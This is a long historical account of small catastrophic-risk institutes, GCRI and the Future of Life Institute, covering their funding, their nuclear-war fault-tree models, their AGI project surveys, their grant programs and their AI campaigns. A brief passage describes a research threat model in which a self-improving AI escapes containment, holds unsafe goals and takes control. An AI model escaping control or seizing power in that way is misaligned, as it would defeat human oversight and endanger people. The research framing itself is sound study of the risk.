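GCRI also has no faculty to satisfy, so when it had the money it could hire a political scientist and an ethicist without the appointment panels that limited the Future of Humanity Institute. It can change direction quickly. Baum became worried about American democracy after the 2024 election, and by April 2025 he had published the first of a series of articles on how democracy affects catastrophic risk. A university researcher with a grant for something else would probably have had to finish that work first.

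The main argument for independence is that it lets an institute work across risks. For example, a nuclear explosion could deflect an asteroid heading for the Earth, but a program to prepare for this might make nuclear war more likely. An agency responsible only for asteroids would have little reason to study that trade-off, but GCRI did so in 2019. It found that the program might still reduce the total danger, even though asteroids may be a much smaller risk than nuclear war.

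GCRI uses "global catastrophic risk" in a narrower sense than most people do. Baum (2015) told effective altruists that GCRI focuses on catastrophes that could cause major permanent harm, which is close to what others call existential risk.

### A few hundred thousand dollars a year

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute has operated under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that handles its money, so the institute's own annual reports are the best public record of its finances.

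| Year | Approximate annual budget | Reserves would last until | People advised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $250,000 | Early 2021 | More than 50 |
| 2020 | $300,000 | Early 2022 | 50 |
| 2021 | $400,000 | Early 2023 | 81 |

In each of these years GCRI had enough money for little more than the following year. It hoped to grow much larger, and in 2019 it tried to raise up to $1.5 million.

GCRI had no faculty telling it what to study, but its funding influenced its research in a similar way. Much of the money came from Gordon Irlam, who gave $250,000 for work on AI in 2020 and had given the same amount a year earlier. Each gift was about as large as GCRI's whole budget for 2019. GCRI had planned to work on seven topics in 2019, including nanotechnology and the aftermath of catastrophes, but it spent most of its time on AI and none on those two. In 2021 all nine of its new publications were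 about AI, which GCRI's *2021 Annual Report* (2021) attributes to Irlam's funding.

Some donors did give unrestricted funding. In 2020 GCRI received $90,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and $50,000 from the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb. Both gave through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had given GCRI nearly $450,000 by June 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Global Catastrophic Risk Institute*.

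The team peaked at five in 2021 and 2022. In late 2024 Barrett left for a job at the US Department of Homeland Security, leaving Baum as the only member of the core team. Baum writes in GCRI's *2024 Annual Report* (2024) that he considered closing the institute. He blames a "siloed environment" in which funders prefer work on single risks, but also takes full responsibility for the institute's small size and says he should have made many improvements much earlier.

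GCRI is still publishing. Baum (2026) lists a March collection of articles on world peace and an August report, written with four colleagues, on how armed forces affect catastrophic risk.

### How a false alarm could start a nuclear war

Baum and Barrett came from risk analysis, the field in which engineers estimate how often a system such as a nuclear power plant will fail. One of its standard tools is the fault tree, which has the disaster at the top and its possible causes underneath, joined by gates. An AND gate means that all the events below it must happen, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough.

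In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) built a fault tree for inadvertent war between the United States and Russia, in which one country mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. The study does not cover deliberate attacks or unauthorized launches.

The American warning system has three stages. If one type of sensor, such as a satellite, detects a possible missile, officers investigate. If a second type, such as radar, seems to confirm it, they hold a more serious review. If they are then highly confident that the attack is real, they brief the president, who has to decide whether to launch before the incoming missiles arrive. Between 1977 and 1983 there were 43 to 255 first-stage alarms a year, and either zero or two second-stage alarms. No American alarm is known to have reached the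 third stage. Russia had a roughly equivalent alarm in 1995, when its leaders mistook a Norwegian scientific rocket for a possible missile.

In calm times, a false alarm normally has to get past both types of sensor. In a crisis, a single alarm that officers cannot explain in time may be enough. The table below simplifies the calculation. The alarm rates are averages of the American data, doubled because Barrett and colleagues assume that Russia has the same number. They think the most likely rate is about one crisis every 50 years, and this example assumes that each crisis lasts 20 days. The last two probabilities are invented for illustration.

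| | Calm times | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms per year, both countries | 1.7 (two sensors) | 285 (one sensor) |
| Share of the time | Nearly 100% | 0.11% |
| Chance that an alarm reaches a leader as an apparent attack | 2% | 10% |
| Chance that the leader launches | 25% | 25% |
| Mistaken launches per year | 0.0085 | 0.0078 |

Each column is a series of AND gates, so we multiply the numbers going down. A war could start in either way, so the OR gate at the top adds the two results, giving about 0.016 mistaken launches a year. If *x* is that rate, the chance of at least one launch in *t* years is

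1 − e^(−*xt*)

which is about 1.6% for one year and more than half for 50 years. In this example the two countries spend only about one day in 900 in a crisis, but crises cause almost half of the risk.

Barrett and colleagues used ranges instead of single numbers because they were very unsure about most of the inputs. A computer picked a random value from each range, calculated the risk, and repeated this 10,000 times. The average chance of inadvertent war was 2% per year, and the median was 0.9%. The 5th percentile was 0.02% and the 95th was 7%. The average fell to 1% when they assumed that leaders would never believe an alarm in calm times.

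The model is more useful for comparing policies. A false alarm from one sensor is dangerous only if officers cannot explain it in time. Barrett and colleagues assume that if officers take *y* minutes on average to explain an alarm and have *w* minutes available, the chance that it remains unexplained is e^(−*w*/*y*). For example, if officers take five minutes on average, 14% of alarms are still unexplained after 10 minutes and 2% after 20. Moving missile submarines farther from the other country's coast would give both sides more time.

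| Policy | Median risk per year if one country adopts it | If both do |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Keep missile submarines far from the other country | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Take forces off alert half of the time | 0.7% | 0.5% |

We can trust these comparisons somewhat more than the risk estimates, because a mistake about, for example, how often crises happen affects the figures both before and after the change. But each policy has its own problems. A country that promised to keep its submarines far away could secretly move them closer and use the other side's trust to launch a surprise attack.

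The weakest part of the model is its estimate of the chance that a leader will launch. No leader has ever done so in response to a false alarm, and Barrett and colleagues knew of only one who had explicitly considered it. For events that have never happened, they use a formula that initially treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *n* cases without a launch, the average estimate is 1/(*n* + 2). With only one case, that would be one in three, which reflects the lack of evidence more than how leaders behave. They acknowledge that the method's shortcomings may be most obvious here.

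Elsewhere in the model, the same formula means that halving the number of false alarms reduces the estimated risk by less than half. If there have been fewer serious alarms, there is less evidence that officers handle them safely, so the model assigns each alarm a higher chance of going wrong.

The historical record is only weak evidence about whether 2% is right. If the annual risk were 2%, there would be a 47% chance of getting through the 37 years from 1975 to 2012 without an inadvertent war. Barrett and colleagues calculate that those years are strong evidence only against estimates above about 8%. Their alarm data were also 30 years old when they wrote, because the US military had stopped releasing the figures. In 2018 GCRI published a broader model covering 14 ways a nuclear war could start, along with a set of 60 historical incidents.

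### An AI catastrophe without numbers

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, applied the same method to AI. They considered a system that repeatedly improves itself until it is much more intelligent than people and then takes control. Six things must all be true for this to end in catastrophe:

- It is possible for AI to become superintelligent by improving itself.
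- People build an AI that can start the process.
- They fail to contain it.
- They fail to give it safe goals.
- It does not develop safe goals by itself.
- Nothing deters it from acting on its unsafe goals.

Barrett and Baum did not estimate any probabilities, because they thought doing so properly would take much more research. The total risk would depend heavily on those probabilities. It would be 1.6% if each condition had a 50% chance of being true, and 53% if each had a 90% chance.

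Multiplying the probabilities can also be misleading, because the conditions are not independent. Suppose half of AI companies are careful and have a 10% chance of failing at each of two tasks, containing an AI and giving it safe goals, while the other half are careless and have a 90% chance of failing at each. The average chance of failure is 50% for each task, so multiplying gives a 25% chance that a company fails at both. The actual chance is 41%, because the careless companies tend to fail at both.

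Barrett and Baum did not always know which gate to use. They list four kinds of safety measures that developers could build into an AI before it starts to improve itself, such as giving it safe goals or making it open to correction. If any one of these is enough for safety, all four have to fail before there is a problem, which calls for an AND gate, but if all four are necessary, a single failure causes a problem, which calls for an OR gate. They labeled the gate in this part of the diagram "AND/OR?". If each measure has an independent 20% chance of failing, the chance that this stage fails is 0.16% with an AND gate and 59% with an OR gate, so two people who agree on each measure's chance of failing could still disagree about the stage as a whole by a factor of almost 400.

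The diagram can still help people see what they disagree about and where a safety measure might work. For example, Barrett and Baum suggest that boards could review risky AI projects before they begin, much as the US government reviews some dangerous biological research. But a government could not use the diagram to decide how to divide spending between such boards and containment research. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds this problem in analyses of catastrophic AI risk more generally.

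In a 2024 paper, Baum proposed seven criteria for judging whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could take over the world. He found that existing models fell short on all seven. Models have improved greatly since then, so the criteria are now mainly useful as a list of what to watch. In 2026 he still considered an imminent takeover unlikely but called the uncertainty worrying.

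### Counting the projects that aim at general AI

GCRI has also tried to find out who is building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across a wide range of subjects. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) was the first survey of its kind and identified 45 projects. Readers have downloaded it more than 7,000 times from one research site.

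Three years later, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, repeated the search. They used only public information, including journals, conference papers and company websites. They added two databases, one of companies and one of software projects, and followed up suggestions from readers of the first survey. For each project they recorded seven things:

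- the type of institution
- its country or countries
- its size
- its stated goals
- any military connections
- whether it published its code
- how much it worked on safety

The second survey found 72 projects in 37 countries, compared with 45 in 30 countries in the first. GCRI explains that part of the increase came from a better search, which turned up projects that Baum had missed. A recount for 2017 came to 70 projects in 36 countries, so the first survey had missed more than a third of them. Thirteen of those 70 had ended by 2020 and 15 new ones had started, a net increase of only two.

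Most of the projects in 2020 belonged to one of three groups. The first was companies that worked on safety and said they wanted to benefit humanity. The second was academic projects, which mostly aimed to advance knowledge and did little on safety. The third was many small companies with various goals and no safety work. Few companies said they wanted to make a profit, though presumably many did, so public statements may reveal little about a project's goals. The survey found no large government projects, but a search of public documents could easily miss a secret one.

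The count gives a small university group the same weight as a company more than 100 times its size. It is useful for seeing who is interested in AGI, but a regulator who wants to know who might build it first would learn more from each project's money and computing power.

### Other small institutes

The aftermath of a catastrophe, one of the topics GCRI neglected in 2019, became the main subject of the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which the engineer David Denkenberger co-founded in 2017. Denkenberger worked with Baum on what survivors would eat, which the Future of Life Institute's *OK, we survived the cataclysm. Now what?* describes as a central question for GCRI.

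ALLFED looks for foods people could still produce if soot or dust blocked the sunlight. In 2022, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that more than five billion people could starve after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia. In a 2024 study, Florian Ulrich Jehn and colleagues simulated growing seaweed in tropical oceans after a nuclear war. They found that farms could produce the equivalent of 45% of humanity's food needs within 9 to 14 months. People could eat only part of it because seaweed contains a lot of iodine, and the rest would become animal feed and fuel. Building the farms fast enough was a bigger obstacle than the seaweed's growth rate, because countries would have to supply rope and ships soon after a war that had disrupted industry and trade.

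ALLFED also worked on food with the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a group of Spanish-speaking researchers. In 2023 they published a plan for how Argentina could respond to a sudden loss of sunlight, for example by planting cold-tolerant crops. Argentina normally grows far more food than its people eat, so a successful response would also matter to countries that import from it. The plan covers Argentina's farms in more detail than a global study probably would, and Argentine officials can read it in their own language.

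In 2023, Matt Boyd, who runs the small research company Adapt Research in New Zealand, and Nick Wilson of the University of Otago compared 38 island countries to see which could best survive a long period without normal sunlight. Australia and New Zealand were among the most promising because they grow so much food. But New Zealand closed its only oil refinery in 2022, and without imported fuel its farmers might be unable to harvest or transport what they grew.

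Other groups set up close to the people they wanted to influence. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance is in Geneva, near many United Nations agencies. In 2023 it wrote a study of existential risk and new technology for the UN's disaster-reduction office. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, known for the "Future Proof" report, advises the British government. In 2024 the centre called for an official system for reporting AI accidents and failures, noting that news outlets had recorded more than 10,000 since 2014.

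The Existential Risk Observatory in Amsterdam tries to reach the public instead. In 2023 it tested whether news coverage changes what people worry about. It asked people in the United States and the Netherlands what might cause human extinction, showed them an article or video about the dangers of AI, and asked again. More of them mentioned AI the second time, which is unsurprising so soon after reading or watching something about it. The result does not show that they would vote differently or do anything else about the risk.

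Some small organizations still cover many risks. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) deals with climate change, biodiversity collapse, weapons of mass destruction, military AI and asteroids. The Odyssean Institute, a British charity, lists modeling the collapse of civilization and setting up citizens' assemblies among its purposes in its *Trustees’ Annual Report* (2025). The assemblies would give the public some of the influence that Cremer and Kemp want it to have.

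### Money, founders and standing

Small institutes often have to raise money for the next year while doing this year's research, whereas the Leverhulme Centre could plan its work around a ten-year grant. An institute with only a year of savings can't promise its staff long-term jobs. In April 2025 ALLFED appealed for $800,000 to avoid cutting half of its programs. Work on AI attracts more money, but institutes that do it may still have to raise funds year by year. The Center on Long-Term Risk, an independent institute that studies the worst possible outcomes of advanced AI, was trying to raise $400,000 to cover its planned 2026 budget, according to its *Annual Review and Fundraiser 2025* (2025).

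The shortage is worse for institutes that study many risks, because donors tend to choose one. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) covers the 89 organizations that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, GCRI's former supporter, recommended for grants that year. About 86% of the money was for AI.

Small institutes also depend heavily on their founders. When Barrett left, GCRI lost half of its founding team and the only director of research it had had since 2011. If Baum left too, the core team would have nobody to take over. This dependence also affects the institute's research, which now follows one person's interests. Other small institutes have managed a change of leader. For example, the Center on Long-Term Risk replaced its executive director in January 2025 and kept working.

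Lack of standing is harder to measure. It mattered less in the early days, when there were few experts. When GiveWell, a charity evaluator, first investigated global catastrophic risks, it relied mainly on conversations with Baum and Carl Shulman of the Future of Humanity Institute. Officials and journalists now have many more experts to ask, and they already recognize the names of Oxford and Cambridge. GCRI's own staff have sometimes worked through better-known institutions. Barrett began advising the US government's standards agency on AI risks with money raised by GCRI, then continued that work as a fellow at the University of California, Berkeley. *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, which he wrote for RAND, a much larger American think tank, presented the danger of accidental nuclear war to a policy audience.

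Baum has come to doubt that experts should aim for access to officials. In July 2026 he wrote that he and his colleagues had mostly given politically neutral advice directly to governments, which "cuts ordinary citizens out of the policy process". He now wants experts to help citizens organize, and cites the 1980s nuclear arms control campaign as an example of what this can achieve. A one-person research institute can supply a mass movement with evidence but is not well equipped to organize one.

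Independence has at least kept GCRI open. It can operate with one employee and no office, while both Oxford institutes, which had far more money and prestige, have closed. But survival is a low standard, and GCRI advised far fewer people interested in the field in 2024 (23) than in 2021 (81).

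## Paying for research and convening scientists: the Future of Life Institute to 2021

Like the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Future of Life Institute has never belonged to a university, but it started with much better connections. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who had worked with Bostrom on the risks of particle colliders, founded it in March 2014. His four co-founders were Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz; Jaan Tallinn, who had already helped start Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk; and Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark, doctoral students in the Boston area.

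At that time, an AI researcher who worried about superintelligent machines had good reason to keep quiet, because colleagues might dismiss the worry as science fiction. If many researchers felt this way, each could be waiting for someone else to speak first. The institute responded by bringing leading researchers together, getting them to say publicly that safety was a proper subject for research, and then paying for the research. The order mattered because few computer scientists would apply for a grant on a subject that might embarrass them. The money was also necessary, since a public statement alone would not support any graduate students.

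This plan works only if embarrassment is the main obstacle. Some researchers, such as Andrew Ng, thought the danger was too distant to work on.

### The Puerto Rico conference

The institute held its first big conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, in January 2015, with money from Tallinn. The organizing committee included three founders of DeepMind and senior researchers from Google and Microsoft, according to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). The organizers kept journalists out and asked participants not to repeat anyone's remarks without permission, so people could admit worries or change their minds in private.

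Bostrom and Elon Musk spoke in a session on whether an "intelligence explosion" was science or fiction. Other sessions covered jobs and who should pay when a self-driving car kills someone. Most of the AI researchers at the event guessed that human-level AI would arrive before 2060, according to the news site Pressenza.

After the conference, the institute published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", along with a list of research questions. The signers included the founders of DeepMind and leading AI researchers at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. They agreed that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". That goal is hard to oppose, so people who cared only about faulty software could sign alongside people who feared extinction. This helped the institute attract prominent signers, but it also makes the signatures weak evidence of how many researchers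 feared a catastrophe.

### How the institute gave away Musk's money

Musk pledged $10 million within days, explaining that "all these leading AI researchers" were saying safety was important and that he agreed with them (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*).

The institute planned to spend about $6 million of this in a first round. Its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) excluded projects that only made AI more capable. Reviewers gave priority to work that would still be useful if AI became far more capable than it was then. They also multiplied a project's chance of success by its importance, so a project with a 10% chance could beat one with a 90% chance if its success would matter more than nine times as much.

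Applicants first sent a short summary and a rough budget. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI grant results* (2015), about 300 applied, asking for a total of about $100 million, and the institute invited roughly the best quarter to write full proposals. Outside experts reviewed the proposals confidentially, and a panel of scientists ranked them. On 1 July 2015 the institute announced 37 winners, who were to share about $7 million.

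Open Philanthropy supplied $1,186,000 of that money. It explained in GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) that good proposals would otherwise have gone unfunded. Musk's donation also required the institute to spend $2 million a year for three years, which made it hard to support short projects. Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy and later a co-founder of Anthropic, sat on the review panel. Open Philanthropy recalls that he argued for 11 proposals in the first round. Ten advanced, and four won grants.

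| Recipient | Subject | Grant |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, Oxford, with Cambridge | A center for AI policy | $1,500,000 |
| Stuart Russell, Berkeley | Teaching AI what people want | $342,727 |
| Owain Evans, Oxford | Learning values from people who make mistakes | $227,212 |
| Wendell Wallach, Yale | Workshops on controlling autonomous machines | $180,000 |
| Heather Roff, Denver | Human control of AI weapons | About $136,000 |
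| Owen Cotton-Barratt, Oxford | Which AI safety work to do first | $119,670 |
| Katja Grace, AI Impacts | Forecasting AI progress | $49,310 |

The three Oxford grants came to more than $1.8 million, about a quarter of the total, although Bostrom was to share his grant with Cambridge. Daniel Dewey, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, had helped run the competition. Open Philanthropy disclosed this, along with many friendships between its own staff and the applicants, but still thought the panel had chosen on quality. The field was so small that knowledgeable organizers who did not know the applicants would have been hard to find.

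A more serious weakness was that the grants were small. The institute told finalists that requests for less than $100,000 had a better chance, and some strong applicants withdrew. Open Philanthropy suspected this was partly why few of the winning projects dealt with deep learning, the method behind nearly all of today's leading AI systems. It later calculated that many of the projects received about $60,000 a year, less than the cost of one graduate student.

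The institute gave another $2 million of Musk's money to ten projects in 2018, as Conn (2018) describes in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*. Allan Dafoe's governance program, which had moved to Oxford, received $276,000.

### What three of the grants produced

Russell wanted machines that would learn what people want instead of pursuing a fixed goal. He often mentions King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and had his wish granted literally. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues described this learning as a game between a person and a robot. Both try to get the person what she wants, but only she knows what that is, so the robot has to learn it by watching her.

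In one of their examples, the person makes two items, each a staple or a paperclip, while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose she values a staple at 51 cents and a paperclip at 49. If she considered only her own two items, she would make two staples, worth $1.02. But the robot would then conclude that she strongly prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth $45.90. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth two cents less, but the robot will make 50 of each, worth $50, which is $4.10 more.

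Earlier methods assumed that a person being watched does what is best at the time. The example shows that people have a reason to teach instead, so a robot that assumes otherwise can misunderstand them. In simulations with 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, robots did better after demonstrations designed to teach. The people were simulated too, however, and Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues acknowledged that real people would not follow the perfectly coordinated plan their mathematics assumes. They also thanked several other funders, including the US military's research agency, so the institute can take only part of the credit.

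Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University received a grant to study how AI could cope with situations its designers had not foreseen. He and Dan Hendrycks, then a doctoral student, published *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) with the institute's support. They added blur, snow, static and other kinds of damage to photographs and tested whether image-recognition programs could still identify what the photographs showed.

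On the damaged pictures, ResNet-50 made about 77% as many errors as AlexNet, a famous program from 2012. But ResNet-50 was better at recognizing undamaged pictures too. When Hendrycks and Dietterich measured how much accuracy each program lost because of the damage, ResNet-50 lost about 5% more than AlexNet. Programs had become more accurate over the years without becoming better at coping with damage, though much larger programs did improve on this measure. Other researchers adopted the test widely, and Hendrycks went on to co-found the Center for AI Safety.

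The largest grant mainly paid for staff at Bostrom's new center, which hired Jan Leike and Miles Brundage. Brundage led the 2018 forecast of AI misuse with Shahar Avin, and Leike later led safety teams at OpenAI and Anthropic. The grant gave them jobs in the subject when few existed, though they might have had similar careers without it.

### The Asilomar principles

In January 2017 the institute held another conference at Asilomar, on the California coast, where biologists had agreed on precautions for genetic engineering in 1975. Beforehand, the organizers collected recommendations from many reports on AI and condensed them into a list of principles. They sent the list to the participants, who suggested changes. At the conference, small groups debated and rewrote the principles. The organizers then surveyed the participants and kept the 23 principles that at least 90% of them agreed with.

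With just over 100 people taking part, about a dozen could block a principle. This kept out ideas that only one faction supported, but it also favored vague wording. One principle reads, "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI signed the list.

That principle has fared poorly. AI companies share some safety research, and in 2023 four of them set up the Frontier Model Forum for this purpose, but they also compete to release models quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it might adjust its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to say so publicly. The participants at Asilomar had not agreed on what counted as corner-cutting or who would check for it.

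### Autonomous weapons and *Slaughterbots*

The institute took a more specific position on weapons in July 2015, when it worked with Russell and Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, on an open letter calling for a ban on offensive weapons that choose and attack targets without meaningful human control. The thousands of researchers who signed it argued that such weapons, unlike nuclear bombs, need no rare materials, so they would become cheap once a major power started producing them, and terrorists and dictators would soon get them. The signatories accepted that machines could spare soldiers' lives, but feared this would make it easier for governments to go to war.

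In 2018 the institute published a pledge whose signers promised never to help develop or use lethal autonomous weapons. More than 160 companies and organizations signed, including Google DeepMind. In February 2025 Google dropped a separate promise not to build AI for weapons.

The institute also made a short film with Russell, *Slaughterbots*, which he presented in November 2017 at the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. In the film, palm-sized drones use face recognition to find people and kill them with a small explosive charge. Unknown attackers send swarms of the drones to murder politicians and student activists. Millions of people watched the film online.

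Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, called the film misleading. He argued that governments would develop defenses, that even simple nets could stop such small drones, and that terrorists could not produce them in large numbers. Russell, Tegmark, Aguirre and their colleague Ariel Conn replied that the danger was mass production by arms manufacturers, which a treaty could prevent.

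Both sides were partly right. Armies in Ukraine use small explosive drones in huge numbers, but soldiers also protect roads and vehicles with nets, as Scharre expected. No drone swarm is known to have used facial recognition to hunt down civilians.

### Nuclear weapons, disease and a new grant program

The institute's work on other risks was mostly advocacy. At the institute's conference at MIT in April 2016, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, announced that the city council had voted to withdraw its $1 billion pension fund from companies that make nuclear weapons. The next year, more than 3,000 scientists signed the institute's letter supporting a UN treaty to ban those weapons.

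In 2017 it also began giving an annual prize to people who had made the world safer without much credit. The first went to the family of Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet officer who refused to approve the launch of a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis. The second honored Stanislav Petrov, who in 1983 correctly judged that a warning of an American attack was a false alarm. Sandberg notes that the Future of Humanity Institute had already named two seminar rooms after the two men. Later winners included Matthew Meselson, a biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, and two leaders of the effort to eradicate smallpox. The prizes drew attention to nuclear and biological dangers at little cost, but the institute's research competitions in these years were all about AI.

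In July 2021, after a large gift from the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin, the institute announced a $25 million grant program for "AI existential safety". It probably would not have used that phrase in 2015, when it asked for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and paid for a study of the economy.

The new program began with fellowships for doctoral students and recent graduates. Postdoctoral fellows in the United States, Britain or Canada received $80,000 a year and up to $10,000 for expenses, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI July 2022 Newsletter* (2022). That was more than many entire projects had received in 2015. The fellowships lasted three years, but the institute had to renew each one every year. Open Philanthropy had concluded from the first program that grants guaranteed for several years would help researchers plan.

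### Did the institute make AI safety respectable?

Some evidence suggests that the institute changed minds. Open Philanthropy, whose staff attended the Puerto Rico conference, thought it had led many prominent people with no previous interest in AI safety to take the subject more seriously. An official at the National Science Foundation, the main US funder of academic computer science, contacted Russell partly because of the open letter, and Russell persuaded the foundation to include language similar to the letter's in a call for proposals. By the institute's count, its grantees had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and organized or attended 87 workshops by early 2017.

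Those totals overstate the effect, because some of the work would have happened anyway. Open Philanthropy thought this was fairly likely for eight grants to effective altruists. It also worried that some academics had described their existing research as safety work to get money. Open Philanthropy was partly judging its own grant, and the institute's staff read the review before publication. The review did admit uncertainty about how large the benefits were.

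Others had also been making the subject respectable. *Superintelligence* came out six months before the Puerto Rico conference, and the Future of Humanity Institute's researchers were starting to publish at mainstream AI conferences. Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who helped organize the Puerto Rico meeting, had led a panel on the long-term future of AI for the field's main professional association in 2008 and 2009. Russell was advising Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk by February 2014, according to GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014).

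Progress in AI was probably the most important cause in the long run. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, and language models later made the technology's power widely apparent. Even without the institute, researchers would have had to study how to control such systems. Governments now pay for this work too. Britain's AI Security Institute has helped raise £27 million for alignment research, several times what Musk pledged.

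However, the open letter, Musk's pledge and the first grants all came before AlphaGo's victory, so the victory cannot explain them. The institute probably brought mainstream researchers into the subject a few years earlier than they would otherwise have come. In June 2016 Amodei and five co-authors published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which presented AI safety as ordinary machine-learning research and became one of the field's most cited papers. Two of the co-authors, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, had received grants in the 2015 round.

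Some people who took the danger seriously went on to build the technology. Musk and Sutskever both attended the Puerto Rico conference, and 11 months later, in December 2015, Musk helped found OpenAI and Sutskever became its research director. They hoped that a nonprofit laboratory would develop AI more safely than a company would. OpenAI later set up a for-profit arm and became one of DeepMind's main competitors.

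## Campaigning for limits on AI: the Future of Life Institute since 2021

By 2021 the Future of Life Institute had helped make AI safety a normal subject for research, but companies were building more powerful systems every year. The institute still funds scientific work but now puts much of its effort into persuading voters and governments to limit what those companies may build.

### The argument for limits

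Aguirre (2025), the co-founder who now runs the institute, made the fullest case for this change in *Keep the Future Human*. He starts with what companies stand to gain. The world economy produces about $100 trillion a year, and much of that pays for labor, so a company whose AI could replace even a fraction of the workers might earn trillions. If it stopped, its rivals would earn that money instead. Governments similarly fear that another country will gain a decisive military advantage.

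Aguirre does not expect scientists to end this race, because they are "no longer in charge of the process". Even if they learned to make AI do what its owners want, a few companies could end up controlling most of the economy. He concludes that governments must set the limits and lack only the political will to do so. He thinks the public can supply it, since "overwhelming majorities of the general public want slower and more careful AI development".

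Events have supported his view that companies will not stop alone. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind all said they could support a slowdown or pause. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that each would do so only if competitors in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify.

Aguirre wants to prevent companies from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system, with each at or above the level of the most capable people. A superhuman chess program is intelligent but narrow, and a chatbot that waits for instructions has little autonomy. He does not want to stop all AI, and he thinks systems without the full combination, which he calls "Tool AI", could provide many of the benefits people hope for, including new medicines.

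To enforce this, governments would measure and cap the computing power that companies use to train and run AI systems. The training cap would limit how capable a system could become, and the running cap would limit how fast it could work. Developers of the most dangerous systems would have to pay for any harm the systems caused, even if nobody could prove the developers had been careless. They would also have to show that a system was safe and controllable before building it, while makers of simpler tools would face lighter rules. Like the chip controls that Sastry and colleagues studied, the caps would rely on the small number of chipmakers, and governments would probably have to keep lowering the caps as algorithms improved.

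Much of the argument depends on Aguirre's belief that superhuman AI is inherently uncontrollable. Someone who thinks researchers can learn to control it may prefer to keep building carefully, because a long delay could postpone cures for diseases. Aguirre replies that people could still decide to go further once they knew how to do so safely.

### The 2023 pause letter

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. In an open letter dated eight days later, "Pause Giant AI Experiments", the institute asked all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4". It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and hoped the laboratories would use the time to write safety rules that outside experts could audit. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

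The signers included Elon Musk, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. The Future of Life Institute's *Protect what's human* gives two totals for the signatures, more than 33,000 and 31,810. Anyone could sign through a web form, and pranksters added the names of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Xi Jinping, the president of China. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was listed although he had not signed and disagreed with the letter. The institute removed false names and held back new ones until its staff could check them. The total is therefore a poor measure of expert support, though Bengio and Russell defended the letter in public.

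No major laboratory paused. Altman said in April that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5. Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the letter's date. In December Google announced Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4.

Six months after the letter, Tegmark said many company leaders had privately wanted a pause but felt trapped in a race with one another. An open letter could not guarantee that if one company stopped, the others would too. Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought a six-month pause was far too short.

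The institute credits the letter with starting a worldwide discussion of AI safety. Some of that discussion would have happened anyway, because ChatGPT had become famous only a few months earlier. But the letter gave journalists and politicians a simple demand to argue about, which the institute's research grants had never done.

The institute has had less success drawing attention to other risks. In February 2024 it published a letter with The Elders, a group of former world leaders, urging governments to act on climate change, pandemics and nuclear weapons as well as AI. That letter has 2,672 signatures, less than a tenth as many as the pause letter.

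### Grading the companies

The institute published its first AI Safety Index in 2024. It believes competition may reward companies for putting profit before safety, and hopes that publicly grading them will create "reputational pressure" to put safety first.

In the summer 2026 edition, graders assess nine companies on 37 indicators, such as whether outside experts can test a model before its release and whether employees can safely report concerns. The institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a survey of 35 questions. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it.

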